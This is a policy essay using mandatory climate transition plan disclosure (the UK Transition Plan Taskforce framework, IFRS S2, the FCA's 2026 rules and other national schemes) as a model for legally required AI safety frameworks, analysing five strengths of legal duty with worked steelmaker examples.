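# Mandatory climate transition plan disclosure as a model for legally required AI safety frameworks

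## How law can act on a plan a company writes for itself

A transition plan is a company's plan for changing its business to cut greenhouse gas emissions and adapt to a low-carbon economy. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. In both, the company sets its own targets or rules, in its own words, for harm that would mostly fall on other people. Companies started publishing both voluntarily. Governments and standard-setters then began to prescribe what the documents must cover, first for climate and more recently for AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have such laws for AI. The climate rules are older, so they provide some evidence of what these laws can achieve. They also show that such laws can be repealed before they take effect. In February 2026 the EU repealed the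 strongest climate duty, a requirement that large companies carry out their plans, before it had applied to anyone.

### Voluntary pledges and their limits

"Net zero" means cutting emissions and balancing whatever remains by removing carbon from the air. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to pursue efforts to hold global warming to 1.5°C, and in 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that this would mean net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by around the middle of the century. Many large companies then adopted the phrase, but no rule required them to mean the same thing by it. One company might count only the emissions from its own chimneys and vehicles, while another included those from customers using its products. Companies also used different base years and relied to different degrees on offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere). Investors comparing two pledges for 2050 often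 could not tell which was more demanding, and nobody can enforce such a pledge before that year.

Safety frameworks spread faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written them by May 2024, when the UK and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul and the UK government published developers' voluntary promises as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts 16 companies that signed at the time, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the later total at 20. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system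 at all".

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds. A signatory could later change its approach if it publicly explained why, and could withhold sensitive commercial details. The documents' titles also varied. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a Preparedness Framework and an AGI Readiness Policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the industry had not yet agreed on norms for transparency. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a complaint that people paid almost no attention to what the existing documents said or whether companies were following them.

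Enforcement was no better. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet done so, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited that report alongside the new commitments. Tech Monitor reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

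### Five strengths of duty

Suppose a manufacturer has written "we will halve emissions by 2030", and an AI developer has written "we will not release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y". A legislature can respond to these statements in five ways, each stronger than the last.

The law can require a company to disclose a plan if one exists. The manufacturer must then put its target in its annual report, and the developer must publish its release rule. Withholding an existing plan, or an important part of it, would be a breach. A company that has never adopted such a plan has no obligation under this rule. IFRS S2, the international climate reporting standard, works this way. However, a reader who finds no plan in a report cannot tell whether the company has none or is concealing one, and a company that dislikes scrutiny has a reason to keep its intentions informal.

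A duty to disclose the plan or say that there is none removes that ambiguity. If the manufacturer has no target, it must say so, and if the developer would release anything it could build, it must say that it has no release rule. Having no plan is still lawful, but failing to disclose that is a breach. The pressure comes from having to make the disclosure in public. The EU's climate reporting standard, ESRS E1, contains a variant in which a company without a plan says when it will have one.

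The next option is a duty to have a plan and publish it. Either company is in breach if it has published nothing by the deadline, but each still decides how demanding its plan is. The manufacturer could replace its target with a 2 per cent cut by 2050, and the developer could set X so high that no model it expects to build will reach it. A company can also break its plan without breaking the law, so long as the published text is still its actual plan.

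Under a duty to follow its plan, a company breaks the law if it does not do what the plan says. California's SB 53 puts a duty of this kind on large AI developers. A manufacturer that promised to halve its emissions by 2030 is in breach if they stand at 70 per cent of their starting level that year, and a developer that promised not to release a model above X without Y is in breach on the day it does so. An emissions target gives a regulator little to act on for years unless the plan also contains interim steps. A release rule can be enforced as soon as a release breaks it, provided that somebody outside the company can find out that the model was above X and that Y was missing. Either company can avoid a breach by amending its plan first, so the duty is only as strong as the rules on amendment. The duty can also punish the more ambitious company. A manufacturer that promised to halve its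 emissions but cut them by 40 per cent is in breach, while a competitor that promised a 10 per cent cut and achieved it is not.

The strongest option is an adequacy benchmark, an external standard for whether the plan is good enough. If the benchmark is compatibility with 1.5°C, and that requires a 60 per cent cut by 2030 in the manufacturer's sector, a plan to halve emissions is a breach as soon as the company adopts it, even if the company carries it out in full. For the developer, an official or a court would have to decide whether X is low enough and Y strong enough. That requires an agreed level of tolerable risk, and AI has no reference point as settled as 1.5°C. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls both questions crucial but hard to evaluate or write into commitments. A legislature could in principle require an adequate plan without requiring the company to carry it out, though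 the repealed EU duty required both.

### What can be added at any strength

Prescribed structure is a list of headings or data points that the published plan must address. For the manufacturer, headings for the base year and the emissions covered would make its sentence comparable with a competitor's. For the developer, they might cover how it measures X and who decides that Y is in place. It is hard to decide how detailed the list should be, because an inspector cannot tell who has complied with vague requirements, while very specific ones take away the flexibility that was the reason for letting firms write the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, whose regulations ask firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less, with a federal rule on chemical accidents that lists eight topics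 for a plant's operating procedures, from initial startup to equipment inspections.

Assurance is an independent check of reported information. In "limited" assurance, the checker does less work and concludes only that they found no sign of a significant error. "Reasonable" assurance is closer to a financial audit and ends in an opinion on whether the information is free of significant error. Both can cover last year's emissions, or whether a particular safeguard was running on the day of release, but they can't establish that emissions will halve by 2030. Coglianese and Lazer add that auditors whom the firm chooses and pays have an incentive to be lenient, so the regulator has to watch the auditor as well as the firm.

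Liability for false statements is different from a duty to follow the plan. "We have halved emissions" is false if emissions rose. Courts usually treat "We will halve emissions by 2030" as false only if the company did not mean it or had no reasonable basis for it when it published, so a company that tried honestly and failed has usually not made a false statement. Lawyers who fear this liability will tend to remove the specific commitments that make a plan worth reading, and some laws protect honest forecasts for that reason.

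Many reporting duties also require a company to disclose only information that matters enough to its readers, a test called materiality. In reporting for investors, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions. EU sustainability rules also count a company's effects on people and the environment, an approach known as double materiality. Under either test, a cement maker would almost certainly have to disclose its emissions target, but a small law firm might not.

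### When disclosure changes behaviour

A duty that stops at disclosure relies on somebody reading the plan and reacting. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies that force organisations to publish specific facts for a specific public purpose, and describes how such policies work as a cycle. The organisation publishes the facts, users notice and understand them and change what they do, and the organisation then notices this and changes its own conduct. A policy has "effects" if anyone's behaviour changes, but it is "effective" only if the change serves the policy's aim. If nutrition labels led shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels would have effects but would not be effective.

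*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) argues that disclosure works when the information becomes part of decisions that the people who disclose it and the people who use it already make routinely. Since 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade in the window, where diners see it when choosing where to eat. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. The paper also reports that some American hospitals were ten times safer than others, yet rules on disclosing medical errors had not made patients safer. Errors were hard to define and easy to miss, and patients kept choosing hospitals on the advice of their doctors and families.

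A safety framework looks more like the hospital case, because few people will look up a developer's release thresholds before using its chatbot. A transition plan is more likely to reach a reader who can act on it, since investors and lenders study companies for a living. Fung and colleagues found, though, that data on mortgage lending and toxic pollution worked partly by helping community groups put pressure on companies. Journalists, researchers and large corporate customers might use a safety framework in the same way. But it would give them weaker evidence than a hygiene grade does, because it records what a company intends rather than what an inspector found.

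### When a duty to plan is enough

Regulators can prescribe a technology, set a result and leave the method open, or require firms to plan towards a public goal, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. They see the strongest case for it where results are costly to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technology to suit them all. The risks of frontier AI seem to fit both conditions. Carbon dioxide emissions fit the first badly because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out in a footnote, a regulator can calculate them from the inputs a firm uses. On this theory, the case for regulating through plans is stronger for AI than for much of climate policy, where a government could tax or cap emissions directly.

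Coglianese and Lazer then model the firm's choice. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning, and beforehand it expects M to be E(M). Without a law, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C and carries out the plan if M is positive. If both hold, no law is necessary. If E(M) is less than C but M would turn out positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will carry out the plan once it has made it. If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm will plan but not carry out the plan, so the law must make it do so. If E(M) is less than C and M would be negative, which they think is probably the most common case, the law must make the firm both plan and carry out the plan. With an expected penalty P for not carrying out the plan, the firm will carry it out whenever its loss from doing so is smaller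 than P.

Penalties of that kind can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm will prefer not to plan. A law that requires firms to follow their plans therefore also needs to require them to plan.

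The Massachusetts toxics law relies on planning alone: firms must write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they need not follow it, and it stays confidential. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Federal food-safety rules require firms both to write a plan and to follow it, with mixed results. In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants by the Department of Agriculture in 2000–01 found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete analysis of hazards. The department's on-site inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. *Salmonella* in meat still fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent depending on the product, though the before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based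 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Making a company's own rules binding

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, go furthest, with a model they call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances. Public interest groups can comment on the rules before an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite expect such rules to be simpler and quicker to change than general ones, and harder for the company to dismiss as bureaucratic nonsense.

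US law already penalized companies and their officials for departing from plans and specifications the companies had written themselves. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in prison for departing from the mine's own approved roof-support plan, after a collapse killed a miner. Chrysler paid civil penalties for building cars that departed from the specifications in its own application for an emissions certificate. A court upheld the penalties even though Chrysler argued that the cars still met federal emission limits. The law can also penalize departures from a plan that no agency approved in advance. Companies handling oil had to write spill-prevention plans that an engineer certified and that the Environmental Protection Agency normally read only after a spill, yet departing from one could bring a penalty of $5,000 a day.

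The full model has demanding conditions. Legislation must set minimum standards so that the agency has grounds to reject a weak plan. The company needs an internal compliance group that management cannot pressure, headed by a director who commits a crime by failing to report that management has overruled the group. The agency must audit that group and keep some inspectors of its own, and it must inspect small firms directly because they cannot sustain an independent group. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that companies will try to draft rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, and their only answer, which they admit is unsatisfactory, is that companies do this to every kind of rule. They also would not let companies negotiate everything. They argue that the limit on coal dust in mines should be national and fixed, and that a mine that cannot meet it should close.

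## The UK Transition Plan Taskforce framework

The UK wrote detailed headings for transition plans before deciding who would have to use them. At COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, the government promised to make large companies and financial institutions publish such plans. It also announced a Transition Plan Taskforce to work out what a good plan should contain. The Taskforce published its framework in October 2023, but three years later listed companies in the UK are still not required to write a plan.

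### Who wrote it and why

The Taskforce was a response to vague net-zero pledges. In a review of climate reports, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets and writes the rules for companies listed in London, found that such pledges were "often not clear" and sometimes risked being misleading, according to Clifford Chance's *Across the board climate transition planning*.

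The Treasury set up the Taskforce in April 2022 to develop what the FCA's *Sustainability reporting requirements* calls a "market-led" framework. Companies and investors did much of the writing. CGFI's *Transition Plan Taskforce delivers ‘gold standard’ framework for companies and financial institutions* (2023) lists Aviva, Legal & General Investment Management, the London Stock Exchange Group, NatWest and Unilever among the members, and the FCA also took part. This meant that the people who would have to write and read the plans could say which headings were workable, and that companies likely to face a future disclosure duty helped decide what it would cover.

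On 9 October 2023 the Taskforce published the framework with guidance on preparing a plan and on legal considerations. It also produced a summary of existing guidance for 30 sectors, and fuller guides for seven of them, including banks, oil and gas, and metals and mining. The sector guides suggest items that a company "should consider disclosing" in addition to those on the main list. The IFRS Foundation, the body responsible for the international reporting standards, took over the Taskforce's disclosure materials in 2024.

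### Three principles, five elements, 19 sub-elements

The framework has three layers. The top layer consists of three principles: ambition (what the company wants to achieve), action (what it will do) and accountability (how it will make sure this happens). Below them are five elements, which divide into 19 numbered sub-elements, the headings a company writes under. The table follows the diagram in the Transition Plan Taskforce's *The TPT Disclosure Framework* (2023), with some headings shortened or reworded.

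| Principle | Element | Sub-elements |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 1. Foundations | 1.1 Strategic ambition; 1.2 Business model and value chain; 1.3 Key assumptions and external factors |
| Action | 2. Implementation strategy | 2.1 Operations; 2.2 What the company sells; 2.3 Internal policies; 2.4 Financial planning |
| Action | 3. Engagement strategy | 3.1 Value chain; 3.2 Industry; 3.3 Government, public sector, communities and civil society |
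| Accountability | 4. Metrics and targets | 4.1 Governance, engagement, business and operational metrics; 4.2 Financial metrics; 4.3 Greenhouse gas metrics; 4.4 Carbon credits |
| Accountability | 5. Governance | 5.1 Oversight by the board; 5.2 Management roles; 5.3 Company culture; 5.4 Pay and incentives; 5.5 Skills and training |

Under foundations, a company discloses its objectives and priorities, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Transition Plan Taskforce* calls "the Strategic Ambition of its transition plan". The rest of the plan refers back to them. The company then explains what they imply for its business and which outside conditions it is relying on.

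The implementation strategy covers what the company will do in the short, medium and long term: how it will run its sites, what it will sell, which internal policies it will adopt and how it will pay for this. The engagement strategy deals with people the company does not control. A carmaker cannot make low-carbon steel itself, so its plan depends partly on persuading suppliers to do so. The company can describe its lobbying under the heading on government, and readers can compare that with the policies its plan relies on.

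National Law Review's *Transition Plan Taskforce Publishes the Final Disclosure Framework* describes metrics and targets as the figures a company uses to "drive and monitor progress towards the strategic ambition of its transition plan". The framework has a separate heading for carbon credits, the offsets on which net-zero pledges often rely, where a company can disclose that it intends to meet a target by buying them. Under governance, a company discloses "how it is embedding its transition plan within its governance structures and organisational arrangements".

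IAS Plus' *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance* quotes that last requirement as beginning "An entity shall disclose". Accountants draft binding standards this way, and the wording would make the text easy for a regulator to adopt. But the IFRS Foundation describes the framework as a set of recommendations, and its use is voluntary. Every requirement is also only to disclose, so a company that pays its managers nothing extra for cutting emissions can satisfy 5.4 by saying so.

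### A steelmaker's pledge under three of the headings

Suppose that each year a steelmaker produces 2 million tonnes of steel in two blast furnaces of equal size and emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It says on its website, "We are committed to net zero by 2050 and are investing in cleaner steel." Nobody could show this to be wrong for a long time.

Under financial planning (2.4), it might write: "We will spend £500 million between 2027 and 2031 on an electric arc furnace, and will close one blast furnace by December 2031. The board has approved £200 million. The remaining £300 million depends on a government grant we have applied for." An electric arc furnace melts scrap instead of making new iron with coal. If it emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, compared with 2 tonnes for the blast furnace, the company's emissions fall by 1.6 million tonnes a year, or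 40 per cent. The disclosure gives investors a date and a budget, and shows them that more than half of the money is not yet secured.

Under Key assumptions and external factors (1.3), the company would state what the project depends on: "We assume that electricity costs us £70 per megawatt-hour, that the site has a larger grid connection by 2030, and that we can buy a million tonnes of suitable scrap a year." If each tonne of steel takes half a megawatt-hour, the electricity bill is £35 million a year, but it would rise to £50 million at £100 per megawatt-hour. An investor who sees electricity prices rising can ask in 2028 whether the project still makes sense, instead of finding out in 2031.

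Finally, the entry under management roles (5.2) reads, "The chief operating officer is responsible for the closure date and reports on it to the board every quarter." If the closure is delayed, shareholders know whom to question, and the board will find it hard to claim that it wasn't informed.

The company can still leave out a lot. It has written nothing about its second blast furnace, the source of half its present emissions, and could cover it with a sentence about "exploring options". It hasn't said what it will do if the government refuses the grant, or at what electricity price it would cancel the project. A well-informed reader would notice these gaps because the headings point to them, but the framework gives nobody the power to make the company fill them. The framework also sets no minimum pace for cutting emissions. The steelmaker could have chosen 2041 instead of 2031 and still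 used all three headings, and it can publish a new plan next year with a later date.

Similarly, an AI developer's promise to use "appropriate safeguards" would be easier to check if the developer named the safeguard, the test result that triggers it and the executive who approves the release.

### The rules for listed companies

In August 2023, shortly before the framework was published, the FCA announced that it would consult on expectations for transition plans in line with the Taskforce's work. It did not consult until January 2026, when it published *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards* (2026). By then the FCA considered requiring companies to have plans "a matter for Government". Its existing guidance pointed listed companies to recommendations from an earlier international group, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD).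 These favoured disclosing plans but did not set out what a plan should cover.

The FCA proposed requiring listed companies to report against the UK's new climate standard. Companies could choose not to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from their supply chains and customers' use of their products, if they explained why. They would also have to say where to find their transition plan or explain why they had not published one.

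The new standard is part of the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards (UK SRS), the government's version of the international standards. UK SRS S2 is based on IFRS S2 and, like it, covers a transition plan only if the company has one. The government published the final text on 25 February 2026 without start dates. BDO's *Sustainability reporting requirements and regulations for UK companies* explains that the FCA and the government decide separately who must apply the standards and from when. The government has said it will consider requiring wider use as part of a review of corporate reporting.

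The FCA published its final rules on 30 September 2026. It kept the statement about transition plans but dropped mandatory climate reporting. The FCA's *PS26/19* (2026) applies the whole of UK SRS on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company either makes the disclosures or explains why it has not. The rules cover accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028.

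From then on, the steelmaker will have to say whether it has published a plan, and either where the plan is or why it has none. This is close to the second of the five strengths of duty, the duty to disclose a plan or admit to having none, except that the steelmaker can decline to provide the plan's details, which fall under UK SRS S2. If it declines, the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) obliges it to summarise which requirements it has not met, give its reasons, and describe any steps it is taking to meet them in future. The old TCFD-based rule also required a timeframe for those steps, but the FCA left that requirement out of the new rule.

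Much will depend on which explanations the FCA accepts. It plans to publish details of its supervisory approach in the second half of 2027.

### The government's unfinished decision

In June 2025, the government began consulting on stronger transition plan requirements. The consultation closed on 17 September and, according to BDO, set out two options. The first would require companies to explain why if they had published neither a plan nor the related information under UK SRS S2. The FCA has since adopted a very similar rule for listed companies. The second option would require companies to develop a plan and disclose information about it in their annual reporting. Under this option, the government might also require a separate plan document at set intervals, as the Taskforce had recommended. The duty could extend beyond listed companies to other economically significant ones.

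The consultation also covered accountability for delivering a plan, and whether plans should align with the national target of net zero by 2050. These correspond to a duty to follow the plan and an adequacy benchmark, the two strongest kinds of duty. But Linklaters notes that any decision had to fit with the government's ambition to cut the cost of regulation for business by 25 per cent.

The government had still not introduced a requirement by November 2026. Eleven civil society organisations had written to ministers asking them to carry out the governing party's manifesto commitment on transition plans, as E3G's *Joint call by 11 leading civil society organisations* reported. On 5 November, BusinessGreen's *'Now is the time to deliver'* (2026) reported renewed calls for the Prime Minister to honour the promise made at COP26 five years earlier.

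### How many companies publish plans

UK listed companies have not had to state whether they have a transition plan, so a full count would require searching their reports one by one. The figure that circulated when the framework was launched came from CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from companies around the world. *Transition Plan Taskforce Disclosure Framework*, a commentary published that day, cites CDP's finding that only 1 in 200 of the companies submitting data to it had what it considered a credible transition plan. The figure can't be used as a UK rate, because it covers companies worldwide and depends on which ones submit data and on how CDP defines credibility. It also predates the framework, so it can't show whether the framework improved anything.

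The evidence on independent checking is better. A market study by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, found that the share of FTSE 350 companies (roughly the 350 largest on the London market) obtaining assurance on sustainability information rose from 39 per cent in 2019 to 57 per cent in 2023. These figures cover any kind of sustainability information, so they may include companies that had their emissions figures checked but not their transition plans.

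From 2028, the new FCA statements should make it possible to count transition plans. They will also show which companies obtained assurance, from whom and at what level. They won't show how complete the plans are, since a company can truthfully report that it has published a plan even if the plan is two vague pages. To check completeness, somebody would have to compare each plan with a list such as the Taskforce's 19 headings.

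### Complaints about cost and legal exposure

Companies objected to the FCA's January proposals mainly over cost, timing and competitiveness. *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms* (Ingham, 2026) reports that some respondents told the FCA that mandatory climate reporting could make Britain less competitive and "could place disproportionate burdens" on small companies. The Investor Relations Society, whose members handle listed companies' dealings with shareholders, raised similar worries in *Response to FCA consultation paper on aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures* (Cole, 2026). The society supported the standards but was concerned about how quickly and in what order the FCA wanted to introduce them.

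Few of these objections concerned the statement on transition plans, which takes very little work to write. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Institute response to CP26* accepted that companies should say whether they have a plan and where to find it, as long as the FCA did not make them produce one before the government had decided.

Supporters of mandatory plans answer that the cost should be weighed against the investment that better information would attract. According to Linklaters, the UK needs an average of about £130 billion of investment in the transition each year until 2050, most of it from private sources. The E3G letter presents transition plans as an economic opportunity and a way to strengthen energy security. UKSIF, which represents sustainable investors, offers a compromise in which mandatory disclosure would be phased in for both listed and large private companies and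 would build on their existing reporting.

The FCA sided with the objectors. It argued that climate risks affect companies differently and that a uniform duty could produce "lengthy disclosures of limited value to investors". It expects investors to demand the information where it matters, and points out that the existing comply-or-explain rules had already led to high levels of disclosure. In January, however, it had considered companies ready for a mandatory rule because reporting was already high. This record is consistent with either conclusion, but it concerns climate reporting in general and provides little evidence about transition plans, which the comply-or-explain rules barely covered.

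Transition plans carry more legal risk than most climate reporting because they are mostly about the future. If the steelmaker's furnace opens in 2034, the 2031 date will clearly have been wrong, whereas its original pledge about "cleaner steel" would have created no such problem. The Taskforce addressed this risk in its guidance on legal considerations. The law also offers some protection. CMS's *UK Government Publishes Final Sustainability Reporting Standards* notes that section 463 of the Companies Act 2006 applies automatically to UK SRS disclosures in a company's strategic report, the part of the annual report in which directors describe the business and its risks. Under that section, directors are liable for a misleading statement only to the company itself, and only if they knew the statement was untrue or misleading or were reckless as to whether it was. A director who had reasonable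 grounds for believing in the 2031 date, and did believe in it, would therefore not be liable under that section.

Section 463 protection depends on where a statement appears. A steelmaker that puts its dates and budgets in a separate transition plan on its website, as the Taskforce recommended, cannot count on that protection. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to move the plan into the strategic report, where space is short, or to keep the separate document vague.

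## IFRS S2: disclosing a transition plan if the company has one

The UK's new climate standard is one of many national versions of IFRS S2. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) published S2 in June 2023, along with IFRS S1, which sets general rules for sustainability reports. The IFRS Foundation, which already had a board that writes international accounting standards, set up the ISSB at COP26 in 2021.

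The ISSB's standards take effect only where a jurisdiction adopts them, as S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) explains. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, endorsed the standards in 2023, but each country still decides whether to adopt S2, what to change in it and which companies must use it.

### Plans and targets in the standard

The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) defines a transition plan broadly, as the part of a company's strategy that lays out its "targets, actions or resources for its transition towards a lower-carbon economy". Paragraph 14 contains the main rules. A company must disclose how it is responding to climate-related risks and opportunities, including changes to its business model, and how it will pay for this response. If it has a transition plan, it must also disclose information about the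 plan, including its key assumptions and what the plan depends on. It must then report, in figures and words, on the progress of plans it disclosed in earlier years.

In the steelmaker's plan to replace one of its two blast furnaces by December 2031, the electricity price of £70 per megawatt-hour is an assumption, and the larger grid connection and the £300 million government grant are dependencies. If the company discloses the project in its report for 2027, it has to describe the project's progress in its report for 2029. It can postpone the closure to 2041 without breaching S2, but it cannot drop the old date from its reports without saying so.

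Paragraphs 33 to 36 cover targets. For each target, a company must disclose the base period, the end date, any interim milestones and which part of the business the target covers. It must also disclose whether the target is for absolute emissions or for intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output. A company can meet an intensity target without reducing its total emissions. If the steelmaker halves its emissions per tonne of steel but doubles its output, it still emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

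A company with a net target must separately disclose its gross target. Suppose the steelmaker promises to halve its net emissions, from 4 million tonnes to 2 million. The new furnace would bring gross emissions down to 2.4 million tonnes, and the company plans to buy carbon credits for the other 400,000. It has to disclose that its gross target is a 40 per cent cut, that it relies on credits for the rest, what type of credits they are and which scheme will certify them.

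Companies also report each year on their performance against each target, and must explain any revision to it. Under paragraph 34, they disclose whether a third party has validated the target and the method used to set it. A company can comply by disclosing that its target has not been validated, which may be common in some markets. B&FT's *Lessons from early adopters of IFRS S1, S2* (2026) describes a review of 13 of Nigeria's largest listed companies, none of which had a target validated by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate targets against climate science.

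IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose how the latest international climate agreement has informed its climate target, but it does not require the target to be compatible with that agreement, and it sets no other benchmark for whether the target is adequate.

### Why a company might prefer not to have a plan

Paragraph 14 applies to "any climate-related transition plan the entity has". The IFRS Foundation's guidance *Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition, including information about transition plans* (2025) confirms that S2 does not require a company to have a plan. A company that has one need not publish the plan itself, as long as it reports the information S2 requires.

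The guidance compares two companies that have set a climate goal, only one of which has written a formal plan. Both have to explain how they intend to reach the goal, for example by changing their products or working with suppliers. The company with the formal plan must also disclose that the plan exists, along with its key assumptions and dependencies.

This is a small addition, but it covers the information investors most need to test a plan. The steelmaker's managers might therefore keep the furnace project in their board papers, never call it a transition plan, and leave the £70 electricity price out of the annual report. A regulator could object that a board-approved project with a closure date is a plan under S2's broad definition, whatever the company calls it. The company may have to disclose the price anyway if it matters enough to investors.

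A company can avoid much more by having no goal at all, because it then has no target to report against, no missed milestones to explain and no revisions to justify. It still has to disclose its significant climate risks and test its strategy against different climate scenarios, and S2 also covers its emissions. If a steelmaker emitted 4 million tonnes a year and described no response, investors would see that, and some would ask why. The incentive to avoid planning is therefore weaker than it would be if S2 covered only plans, but a company that expects to miss any target it sets still has a reason not to set one.

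S2 also does not require a company to state that it has no plan, so an investor who finds no mention of one in a report cannot be sure why.

### Only what matters to investors

S2 covers only risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The company discloses only information about them that is material to investors, lenders or other creditors.

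Suppose two steelmakers each emit 4 million tonnes a year. One operates in a country with a carbon price of £50 a tonne, so its emissions cost it £200 million a year and its plan for cutting them is clearly material. The other pays nothing for its emissions and sells to customers who don't ask about them. It may still face the risk of a future carbon price, but it has a better argument for disclosing little, even though its emissions do the same damage. The EU's wider test would count that damage whether or not it affected the company's finances.

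This kind of filter would fit AI safety frameworks badly. If a model caused $100 billion of damage, shareholders in a developer worth $10 billion could lose at most $10 billion, so most of the harm would not be a loss to them.

### What became of the Taskforce's headings

The Transition Plan Taskforce disbanded in October 2024. The IFRS Foundation took over 13 of its documents, including the disclosure framework with its 19 headings. A new body, the International Transition Plan Network, took over material such as the Taskforce's advice on preparing a plan. The Foundation then adapted the disclosure material into the guidance it published in June 2025.

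It adjusted advice on how a company should run its business or prepare its plan, anything tied to particular policies or to UK law, and disclosure meant for readers other than investors, lenders and creditors.

The guidance does add detail about what a company might report. On governance, for example, it suggests disclosing whether shareholders vote on the climate goal, whether that vote is binding, and how staff can raise concerns with the board. An oil company might describe the training it gives workers in cutting methane leaks. The guidance also covers plans for adapting to a changing climate, which S2's definition of a transition plan does not mention. An appendix matches S2's requirements to the Taskforce's headings.

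None of these suggestions is compulsory unless S2 itself requires it. The Taskforce wrote "An entity shall disclose", whereas the IFRS Foundation usually writes that a company "might determine that it is relevant" to disclose something. The Foundation says it will monitor what companies disclose and consider strengthening S2's own application guidance, which would require a consultation. It also notes that a country adopting S2 can add requirements, such as an explanation of how a company's targets will help limit warming to 1.5°C.

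### Where S2 applies

S&P Global counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by 22 July 2026, and 11 more that planned to. Adopters in Asia Pacific alone account for about 47 per cent of the world economy, according to research reported in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (Umesh, 2026). Both figures include jurisdictions where companies can choose whether to use the standards, so they overstate how widely companies are legally required to use them.

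Türkiye and Australia already have mandatory reporting. In Jordan, S2 is mandatory from the 2026 financial year, according to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026). The table shows some of the larger mandatory schemes. Its dates come from BDO's *Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026) and, for Australia, from *Regulatory Guide 280* (2025) by ASIC, the country's companies regulator.

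| Jurisdiction | Who must report | From |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Large companies, then medium-sized and smaller ones | Financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025, 1 July 2026 and 1 July 2027 |
| Japan | Companies on the Tokyo exchange's Prime Market worth at least ¥3 trillion, then those worth at least ¥1 trillion | Financial years ending on or after 31 March 2027 and 31 March 2028 |
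| South Korea | Companies on the KOSPI market with assets of at least 10 trillion won, then 5 trillion won | 2027 and 2028 |
| Nigeria | Public entities and government bodies, then small and medium-sized entities | 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2031 |

S&P Global gives 2028 as the starting year for South Korea's largest companies, probably because it counts from the year their first reports appear.

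Other countries have changed the standard or its legal force. Mexico added a requirement for external assurance. China departed furthest from the original by also encouraging companies to consider their effects on people and the environment. Brazil had made reporting mandatory from January 2026, but in June its securities regulator switched to a comply-or-explain basis. New Zealand, which already has its own climate standard, has proposed a version of S2 that would not become mandatory until 2033.

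Indonesia has proposed going further than S2. Its draft rules would require financial firms and listed companies to develop transition plans as well as report on them. The consultation closed in March 2026.

The first reports give mixed evidence on quality. BDO summarises a study of Türkiye's first mandatory year, which found strong formal compliance but differences in how companies reported their plans for cutting emissions. The study attributed the differences to the standards' flexibility. ASIC found that Australia's first reports contained more and better information than companies had published voluntarily.

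### Australia's temporary limits on lawsuits

The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Financial Market Infrastructure and Other Measures) Act 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) made climate reporting compulsory in Australia. Companies report under AASB S2, the Australian version of IFRS S2. For a few years, the law also limits who can sue over some of their statements.

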